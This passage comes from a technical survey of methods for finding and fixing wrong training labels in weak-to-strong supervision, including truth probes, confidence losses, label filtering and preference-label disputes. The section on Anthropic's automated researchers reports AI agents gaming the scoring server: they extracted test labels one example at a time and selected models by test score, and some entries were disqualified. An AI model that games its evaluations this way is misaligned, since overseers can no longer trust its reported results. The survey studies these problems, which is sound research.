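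A probe trained on the weak supervisor's labels can learn the supervisor's misconceptions, as any other classifier can. Developers can avoid this by training on easier statements that people can verify, but the probe must then generalize to harder ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based it on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

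1. Write each question in two versions, such as "Do antibiotics cure the flu? Yes" and "Do antibiotics cure the flu? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the probe could separate the versions by their last word.
4. Train a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability *p*⁻, choosing the weights that minimise the average over all questions of

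[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term measures confidence and prevents this by pushing the smaller probability toward zero.

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
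| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first row, this gives a 10% probability that antibiotics cure the flu.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with language models that are small by current standards. Its accuracy averaged 71% across five models, compared with 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for a supervised probe. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80% to 71%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's answers, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate the errors.

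### Comparing the probe with the label

Once the probe is trained, the developer can treat its score like any other prediction. For instance, the developer could flag a statement labelled true if the probe gives it less than a 20% probability of being true. Experts could first review the statements with the largest gaps between score and label, or the developer could give more weight in training to labels the probe agrees with.

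The accuracies above are too low for checking a fairly clean dataset. In the earlier example, which had 500 wrong labels among 10,000 and assumed independent errors, a probe with 71% accuracy would have a precision of only 11%. Raising the accuracy to 84% would increase the precision to 22%. A probe could still add information to a check based on the model's answers, particularly where the model's answer matches the label but the probe's output does not.

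### Which end means "true"

Contrast-consistent search can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it does not identify which end of the direction means "true", because opposite answers can have the same loss, as in the first two rows of the table. Researchers usually settle this with correct labels. Burns and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever sign does better on the test data, and Mallen and colleagues choose the sign on a labelled validation set.

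A developer with no verified labels could choose the sign that agrees with most of the labels under test. If the supervisor is right with probability *s*, the correctly oriented probe is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a true-or-false question with probability

*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*).

A probe that is better than chance agrees with the supervisor on more than half the statements only if the supervisor is also right more than half the time. Choosing the probe's sign so that the two mostly agree therefore fails on subjects where the supervisor is usually wrong. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 statements about medical myths and gets 400 right, and the probe is 90% accurate whether or not the supervisor is right. The two agree on only 42% of the statements, so the developer reverses the probe. It now flags 420 labels as errors, but only 60 of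 them are wrong, a precision of 14%. With the correct sign, it would have flagged 580 labels with a precision of 93%.

Agreement with the labels can also be misleading when the supervisor is mostly right. If the probe has found a direction that represents what the supervisor would say, it will agree with nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A developer who chooses the probe with the highest agreement will tend to select this kind of probe.

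A few verified labels are enough to choose the probe's sign if one sign is correct for the whole dataset. With 21 verified statements and a probe that is right 80% of the time, a majority vote will choose the wrong sign only about once in 1,000 attempts. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could in principle determine the sign without labels. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, so conjunctions should be true less often than the statements they combine.

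### Models trained to err on cue

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models to test whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that has learned to repeat errors. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error if it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and he judged a review positive if it contained any word from a list of positive words.

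The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. They took the gap in AUROC between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it each method recovered. The best method, a supervised probe that uses both versions of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. The models had therefore kept much of their knowledge in contexts where they had learned to give wrong answers.

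Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the harder test when it also learned only from Alice's easy questions. When it learned from all the data, including the questions with Bob's errors, it recovered only 15%, even though the researchers used correct labels to set its sign. This is a serious weakness for checking labels, because the main attraction of an unsupervised probe is that a developer can train it on the unverified data.

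The choice of layer also matters. Supervised probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answer. A developer who picks the layer where the probe best fits the supervisor's labels may end up with a probe that reproduces the supervisor's errors. Mallen and colleagues instead choose the earliest layer where the probe performs nearly as well as at its best layer, tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

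They also tried to detect unusual processing without deciding which answer was right. Their detector learns how the probes in all layers score Alice's easy questions and measures how far each new example departs from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could pick out labels for an expert to check, but it could not supply replacements.

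### After fine-tuning on wrong answers

The quirky models were still trained to give correct answers for Alice, which favored keeping the truth in their activations. Training a model only on a supervisor's labels doesn't favor this on subjects where the supervisor is always wrong.

A May 2026 study, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026), comes closer to this case. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models with up to 9 billion parameters, one only on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other only on plausible wrong answers. For each model, a probe then distinguished the activations of the two versions. Four of the probes did so perfectly within the first three layers, and the fifth had an AUROC of 0.9997. Four of the probes also had an AUROC above 0.99 on questions from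 MMLU.

These scores do not show that the model trained on wrong answers still represented the truth. The probe learned to identify which version had produced the activations, and any lasting difference between the versions could help it do so. Zolfaghari checked this by fine-tuning two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could also distinguish those almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer in every model, so fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace whatever the data contain.

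The trace of fine-tuning does not seem to explain the whole result, because its direction was nearly unrelated to the one that separated correct from incorrect training. But a representation of truth should still work when questions are reworded, and when Zolfaghari reworded them, the probe's AUROC for the second direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance. Adding this direction to the activations did not reliably change how often the models answered wrongly, and it often made their text incoherent.

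This kind of probe would not help a developer find individual wrong labels, because it would tend to mark everything the second version reads, including statements the supervisor labelled correctly. A more relevant test would be to fine-tune a model only on a supervisor's systematic errors and check whether a probe trained on other, verified statements still ranks true statements above false ones on the affected subject. Zolfaghari's design does not test this, and the paper does not claim that the models still knew the right answers.

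*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some related evidence from judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In one experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 labeled judgments of news articles. When the added labels were correct, the model's answers correctly ranked over 99% of pairs of new articles, where each pair had one human and one AI text. When the labels followed a stereotype that AI writing is more formal, which made half of them wrong, this fell to about 53%. The added labels made little difference to what probes could read from the model's activations at the text itself.

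This suggests that wrong labels can change a model's answers without removing the information behind them. But authorship may be an unusually easy case. Classifiers using only word frequencies separated human from AI texts as well as the probes did, so the information was already in the words. To judge a statement about antibiotics, a model has to recall facts from its memory, which fine-tuning might alter. Also, only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples had wrong labels.

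### Features that stand out more than truth

Even if a model represents the truth, an unsupervised probe may find something else. Contrast-consistent search accepts any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions of a question, such as whether the answer is true or whether a person in the prompt believes it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with school arithmetic problems, where the task was to choose between a right and a wrong solution. Adding a sentence that attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. A developer should therefore keep the supervisor's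 label and reasoning out of the probe's input, since they could have the same effect as the professor's answer.

Removing opinions from the prompt does not help when the distracting feature is part of the statement. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on political claims labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a claim was correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its correctness. These included a supervised probe trained on easy statements and methods that prompt the model for an answer, so the problem isn't limited to contrast-consistent search.

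Suppose a supervisor tends to accept claims from one political side, and the probe has also found political leaning. If the developer chooses the probe's sign to agree with the labels, the probe will confirm the supervisor's biased errors. It will flag the cases where the supervisor accepted a claim from the other side or rejected one from the favoured side, and many of those labels will be right. Relabelling the flagged cases would then make the labels more biased.

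Combining many probes helped in some cases. The only approach that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning was a weighted combination of the directions along which the activations varied most. But on a similar problem with online comments, it tracked toxicity even though the prompt asked about sexual content.

### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Most tests of truth probes use equal numbers of true and false statements, but real training data are often unbalanced. For instance, if a capable model wrote the solutions the supervisor is labelling, most of them may be correct. The "Yes" version of "Is this solution correct?" is then nearly always true, and subtracting the average of the "Yes" versions could remove the information about truth that the probe needs.

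The results only partly fit this explanation. In Canavan and colleagues' arithmetic tests, contrast-consistent search got worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were wrong, it did at least as well as on balanced data, even though the subtraction should cause the same problem in both cases.

The methods did worse on a more realistic task, ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a supervised probe trained on simple comparisons between numbers rather than on the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Verified labels on an easy, unrelated task can therefore be more useful than a large unlabelled sample of the real task, at least with a capable enough model.

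A probe can also give a confident score to a question that has no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the arithmetic solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good probe would score the value judgments near the middle, so most of the variation in its scores would come from the arithmetic. That share would be 50% if scores varied equally on both kinds of question, and it stayed below 60% for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method, including some that ranked the arithmetic solutions well.

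*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that some unsupervised methods had learned only to distinguish arithmetic from politics. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove such a probe's flags on value judgments.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Some labels apply to parts of an answer, such as the steps of a mathematical solution. To check these labels, a probe would have to find where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using solutions by two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each failed solution from many points and let the model finish it several times. They defined the failing step as the one after which the model almost never reached the right answer.

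The failing steps tended to come late, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that picks a late step based only on the solution's length. No single probe beat this rule. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step did no better than the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat the rule in one of two versions. On the larger model, the only probe they tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

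Probes were better at detecting wrong final answers, but they only slightly outperformed simpler methods. A probe trained on whether answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the solution backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78 without access to the activations.

The probe also missed many wrong answers. On the larger model, it gave at least a 50% probability of being correct to 81% of the wrong solutions with a single failing step, and to 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued on another attempt. If the supervisor had labelled all these solutions correct, flagging only those below 50% would have missed the same shares of the errors. A second probe, which differed in its training labels and several other respects, instead gave higher scores to the solutions that could have been rescued. What a probe detects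 therefore depends on how researchers train it as well as on what the model represents.

### Negated statements

Laubrock's study, published in November 2026, also found that the correct sign can change within a dataset. In two base models (models that have had only pretraining), Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", then applied it to negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The probe scored true negated statements above false ones only 18% of the time in one model and 16% in the other, far below chance. The probe's direction seemed to represent whether the city and country matched, and to ignore the word "not".

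The models did represent the truth of the negated statements. A probe trained on those statements separated true from false perfectly in both base models, even though the models' answers were poor and one model's answers ranked most of the pairs the wrong way round. This supports reading activations instead of outputs, but it also shows a probe trained on one kind of sentence can be systematically wrong about another.

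Choosing a single sign for a probe's output cannot correct a probe that is right on most affirmative statements but wrong on most negated ones. Suppose a supervisor correctly labels 500 statements of each kind, and the probe is right on 95% of the affirmative statements and 20% of the negated ones. It agrees with 57.5% of the labels overall, so the developer keeps its sign. The probe then flags 25 correct labels on affirmative statements and 400 on negated ones. The label on "Antibiotics do not cure the flu" could be among them, because the probe may give that statement the same low score as "Antibiotics cure the flu".

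More capable models are less prone to this problem. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. With Llama-3.1-8B they beat chance on four, and with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on all six. Further training can also help. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correctly ranked pairs to about 69% in one of Laubrock's two models and about 98% in the other.

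Differences other than negation can also reverse a probe. In several of Laubrock's models, a probe that had learned to recognise AI-written news articles ranked short chat messages in the wrong order more often than not. A developer can guard against such reversals by verifying some labels for each kind of text and each form of statement, and by including negated statements when training the probe. This takes more expert time than setting the sign once, and it only protects against differences the developer thought to check.

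## Training experiments that relabel, down-weight or drop disputed examples

Finding more label errors does not guarantee a better model. In the tests with faulty labelling rules, it often barely improved the final classifier. Researchers can test the effect directly by training one model on the original weak labels and another on the altered ones, then comparing both on questions with trusted answers. They have mostly done this with a small language model as the weak supervisor.

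### The auxiliary confidence loss

In their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues let the strong model's own answers count as part of the training target. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, CE, which is lowest when the model's prediction matches the label. They replaced it with

loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(*p*, *y*) + *α* × CE(*p*, *r*),

where *p* is the strong model's probability that a statement is true, *y* is the weak label, *r* is the strong model's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, and *α* is the weight on that answer. This is the same as training on a single mixed target, (1 − *α*)*y* + *αr*.

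Suppose the weak label for "Antibiotics cure the flu" is 1 (true) and the strong model gives it a 3% probability, which rounds to 0. With *α* = 0.75, the target is 0.25. Training on this example moves the model's probability towards 25% instead of 100%, so its answer can stay "false". With *α* = 0.2, the target would be 0.8, and training would push the answer towards "true". Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues raised *α* from 0 to 0.75 for the largest models and to 0.5 for the others. The model therefore learns the task from the labels first and relies more on its own answers later.

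The loss preserves the strong model's mistakes in the same way. If the correct label is "false" and the model gives "true" a 90% probability, the target probability for "true" with *α* = 0.75 is 0.75, so the model keeps its error.

A model could also satisfy the second term by confidently giving the same answer to everything. To discourage this, the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of the predictions in each batch round to 1, which suits their datasets because about half of the correct answers are "true". With unbalanced data, a developer would have to estimate the share of "true" answers from the weak labels, which may be biased.

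With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on 22 language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. The strong model also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. On a few tasks, it agreed with the correct answers, which it had never seen, more often than with the supervisor's answers.

The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the strong model was smaller, and it did not help on some datasets. A different method worked best for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. It first fine-tuned the strong model on the replies, without any preference labels, which raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

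Burns and colleagues also caution that their supervisors were small models, whose errors may be hard for a large model to imitate. Large models learn from human text, so they may imitate human errors more easily.

### Using the strong model's answer where it probably knows

The confidence loss gives the strong model's answers the same weight whether or not the model is accurate on the subject. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question. They have it answer school science questions from the ARC dataset, mark each answer against the answer key, and train a classifier to predict the mark. The classifier outputs P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

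If P(IK) is above 80%, the strong model's answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise, the weak label is adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples. P(IK) was 99.6% when the question asked which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated and the proposed answer was "cancer". It was 13.4% when the question asked what forms when nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain and the proposed answer was "acid snow".

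The strong model was Qwen-14B, and the table gives the PGR with two different supervisors.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | Qwen-1.8B | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | GPT-2 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | Qwen-1.8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
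| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | Qwen-1.8B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective replacement did best in every row. The confidence loss did badly in one, BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, where it left the strong model with 62% accuracy, below the supervisor's 65%. Selective replacement reached 69% there, still far from the 90% reached with correct labels.

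Much of the improvement remained when no labels were replaced. The method also trains the strong model on correct information about the ARC questions, which the other methods do not use. When Lang, Huang and Li kept this extra training but replaced no labels, the PGR with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. Replacing labels added between 0.03 and 0.08, and adjusting the remaining labels added another 0.03 to 0.07.

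The classifier must also work on subjects where the developer has no answer key. After training on ARC, it separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on the other two datasets. On school arithmetic problems, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. A developer who used it to decide which arithmetic labels to replace would replace them almost regardless of whether the model knew the answer.

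### Replacing all the labels

Some researchers discard the supervisor's labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

*k* × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where P comes from the pretrained model and *k* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The second prevents the search from giving every example the same label, by counting contradictions such as marking two different answers to one arithmetic problem as correct.

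The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor starting point.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA, the questions about popular misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter model reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels. On judging solutions to school arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the larger model reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from individual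 people.

Such a method cannot copy the supervisor's errors, but it can learn the wrong pattern. For example, it could label "Antibiotics cure the flu" and "Antibiotics cure colds" both false, which matches the truth, or both true, which matches what many people believe. A model can predict either pattern. The TruthfulQA result suggests that truth was the easier pattern for the 70-billion-parameter model to follow on those questions, but it may not be on others.

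The method can't recover a supervisor's preference if the model has no information about it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. The method did no better than chance. A few labels from the person with this preference would have provided information that internal consistency could not.

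The kind of error in the labels also affected the result. Llama models did substantially worse when the examples in their prompts had equally accurate labels with random errors instead of the method's labels. A likely reason is that the model would have made the errors in the method's labels anyway, so it learns little from them.

They also tried a version of the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, which labelled 5,000 pairs of replies. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to earn high scores from it. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus judged the replies, so the comparison depends partly on how one Claude model scores another's output.

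### Reading the weak supervisor's activations

If the weak supervisor is a model, its activations may show which of its labels are unreliable. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from those activations whether the supervisor's answer is right, using a different dataset with known answers. They then use the network to score the unverified labels and train the strong model only on those with the highest scores. Unlike methods based on disagreement, this filtering does not use the strong model's predictions.

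The table gives some of their results as test accuracy, with the same number of training examples in the last three columns.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Strong model | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
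| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trusted labels were nearly as good as correct ones in the first two rows, but unfiltered labels already provided most of the improvement. The large strong model answered 79% of the knowledge questions correctly before training, while its supervisor answered 53% correctly, so it may have needed the labels mainly to learn the task's format. Filtering added about one percentage point.

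In the third row, trusted labels did better than correct ones, partly because the answer key does not always give the best move. Where the network trusted a chess move that the key marked wrong, a chess engine often rated that move above the key's, and 66% of the trusted moves in these disputes led to a forced mate. But such cases made up less than 5% of the selected puzzles. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's moves on those puzzles with the key's, accuracy fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of puzzles rather than from their labels. A fair test of a filter should also include training on the selected examples with their labels corrected.

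Filtering can discard most of the data. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small verified sample to choose a threshold that would keep the share of wrong labels below 10%. The threshold met the target, but only 16% of the labels remained.

The trust network became less reliable when the format of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It might also rate a misconception that the supervisor has learned as trustworthy. If the supervisor is a person, the developer has no activations to read.

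### Anthropic's automated researchers

The highest PGR in this line of work came from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR. Each had its own workspace and a suggested direction, such as reweighting the data or studying the model's activations. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic published the project in April and summarises it in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

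The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and the test included data from collections neither model had trained on. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

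Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods, which treat suspicious labels in different ways.

| Method | What makes a label suspicious | What happens to the example | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe with evolution strategy | The probe contradicts it | Training almost never uses it | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | The strong model's answer makes it improbable | The label moves towards the strong model's answer | 0.78 |
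| Overlap density | It does not fit the strong model's representation of similar examples | Training drops it | 0.75 |
| Confidence curriculum | The supervisor is unsure | Training leaves it until the second phase | 0.68 |
| Best human-tuned method | | | 0.23 |

**Truth probe with evolution strategy** applies contrast-consistent search to the strong model's activations for each pair of replies, shown in both orders. It keeps the layer where the probe has the lowest loss and chooses the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels. If the probe and the label agree on an example, its weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. With a multiplier of 0.1, a pair with both confidences at 80% gets a weight of 0.8 if the probe and label agree and 0.08 if they don't. The strong model trains on examples drawn in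 proportion to these weights.

The method never replaces a label with the probe's answer, so wrongly flagging an example does not add a wrong label. But the probe's sign is set by majority agreement with the labels, so it could be reversed on subjects where the supervisor is usually wrong.

The second stage of training uses no labels. The method makes small random changes to the model's weights and favors changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent. A consistent model gives a reply the same chance of being better whichever order the two replies appear in. The method repeats the whole procedure from 16 random starting points and averages the resulting models' predictions after removing the extremes. The researchers give no separate score for the discount on disputed labels, so it is unclear how much the discount contributes to the 0.93.

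The second method, posterior labels, is a version of the Bayesian calculation in which the supervisor's error rate varies by example. The untrained strong model compares the two replies using several prompts and both orders, and the method averages the results to get the starting probability. It then estimates the supervisor's error rates from four things: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the supervisor and the strong model agree. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the new label is close to the strong model's answer. The strong model trains on the new labels, its improved predictions help re-estimate the error rates, and the cycle repeats once more.

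**Overlap density** selects examples whose labels fit in with the others. It scores an example higher if a simple classifier can predict its weak label from the strong model's representation, if neighbouring examples have the same label, if it has many close neighbours, and if the supervisor is moderately unsure. It then keeps the highest-scoring half. This will probably remove random errors but keep systematic ones, because their labels agree with each other.

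The confidence curriculum trains on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, and then on the whole set at a lower learning rate. It does not use the strong model's disagreement with the labels. One of the four methods tuned by the human researchers also trained on confident weak labels, yet none of the four exceeded 0.23. So a good part of the improvement must come from something other than detecting disagreement, possibly better-chosen training details or the way the agents obtained their scores.

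### What unlimited scoring does to the results

The agents had no direct access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR on the test data. This let them choose between methods by test score. The researchers acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set.

Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.60, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 100 will score about 0.73 on average. Some agents went further by training with many random seeds, keeping the model with the best test score and using it to train the next one.

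Agents also extracted test labels from the server by changing their prediction on one example at a time and checking whether the PGR rose, which showed that the new answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task, but this does not remove the milder effect of choosing by test score.

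As a better check, the researchers applied two of the top methods to new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human-tuned result. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on coding. That method relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate on code.

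These datasets also have shortcuts that require neither the weak labels nor the strong model's knowledge. Agents working on them found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and that they could run the code to see whether it worked. The two transferred methods came from the chat task, so they are less likely to have been designed to use these shortcuts.

### The production trial

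Anthropic also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the posterior-label method, which had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the truth-probe method. The data were comparisons of the helpfulness of chat replies. The best version improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The researchers attribute this to the strong model's weak preferences. They prompted the base model to choose between A and B with a single token, and the probabilities of the two answers were too close to correct many labels. Suppose the model gives reply A a 55% chance of being better, the label is B, and the supervisor is 80% accurate. By the Bayesian formula, the label then has a 77% probability of being right, only slightly below the supervisor's 80% accuracy. Training on the new labels is therefore almost the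 same as training on the old ones.

The researchers suspect that the model had more relevant knowledge than its one-token answers showed. They suggest letting it reason before it chooses, but they did not try this. One unsuccessful trial of one method is limited evidence against the approach, but it is the agents' only result from production conditions. So far, the evidence that acting on disagreement improves a model comes mostly from small models and from tasks with known answers.

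### Disputed preferences

Preference labels raise a further problem because two people can reasonably prefer different replies. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the difference over the ten models.

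For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the reward models on average preferred the rejected reply even though they had trained on the label. When the researchers trained a new reward model on only the most disputed 10% of pairs, or only the next 10%, it did worse than random guessing on the validation set. After they flipped the labels in these groups, training on them helped.

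The improvement from flipping does not prove that the original labels were wrong. If a model trained on a group of two-way choices is right 40% of the time, training it on the reversed choices will tend to make it right about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues selected these groups because they conflicted with the pattern in the rest of the data, so flipping them will improve accuracy on a validation set with the same pattern, whether the conflict comes from error or from taste.

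GPT-4's choices matched 96% of the 500 validation-set labels that the reward models supported most strongly, 54% of those on which the reward models were neutral, and 16% of the 500 they disputed most. The disputes are therefore unlikely to be just noise in the reward models. But GPT-4 is also a language model and may share the reward models' preferences.

The measured benefit depended on whose labels counted as correct. Ordinary training scored higher than training with flipped labels on the original validation labels, but flipping gave better and more stable results on labels from GPT-4. The researchers conclude that ordinary training had fitted the noise in the human labels. It could equally have learned human preferences that GPT-4 does not share. GPT-4 also judged chatbots trained with the reward models, and it found that flipping clearly improved harmlessness and improved helpfulness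 by less. This may be because people agree more about which reply is harmful than about which is helpful, so that flipping corrects more real errors in the harmlessness labels.

Some disputed pairs have no right label. In one pair, a user asks for help setting up a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. The reward models' scores for the two replies differed by 0.003 on average, and no expert could call either label wrong.

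Flipping labels on matters of taste also makes a reward model too certain. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter reply in a large group of similar pairs. A reward model that fits their labels scores shorter replies about 0.85 higher. If the developer flips the other 30% of labels as errors, no label favours longer replies any more, and training keeps widening the gap in scores. A chatbot trained on these scores would then have a much stronger incentive to be brief.

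More recent work still tends to equate disagreement with error. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a confident-learning tool on five preference datasets and treated the share of labels it flagged as an estimate of noise. The tool flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

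Many of the flags behind the last figure are probably not errors. If they all were, people's choices in SHP would be hardly better than coin tosses. Pan and colleagues work with labels on single replies, and the better of two poor replies may look mislabelled when it appears alone as a preferred reply. A model that cannot predict people's tastes will also produce many flags. Pan and colleagues' training method leaves out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples. They report that it did better than other methods for noisy data, but it could remove minority preferences along with mistakes.

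Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate for each pair the probability *ε* that someone recorded the preference the wrong way round. Their loss is

−log[(1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*(1 − *p*)],

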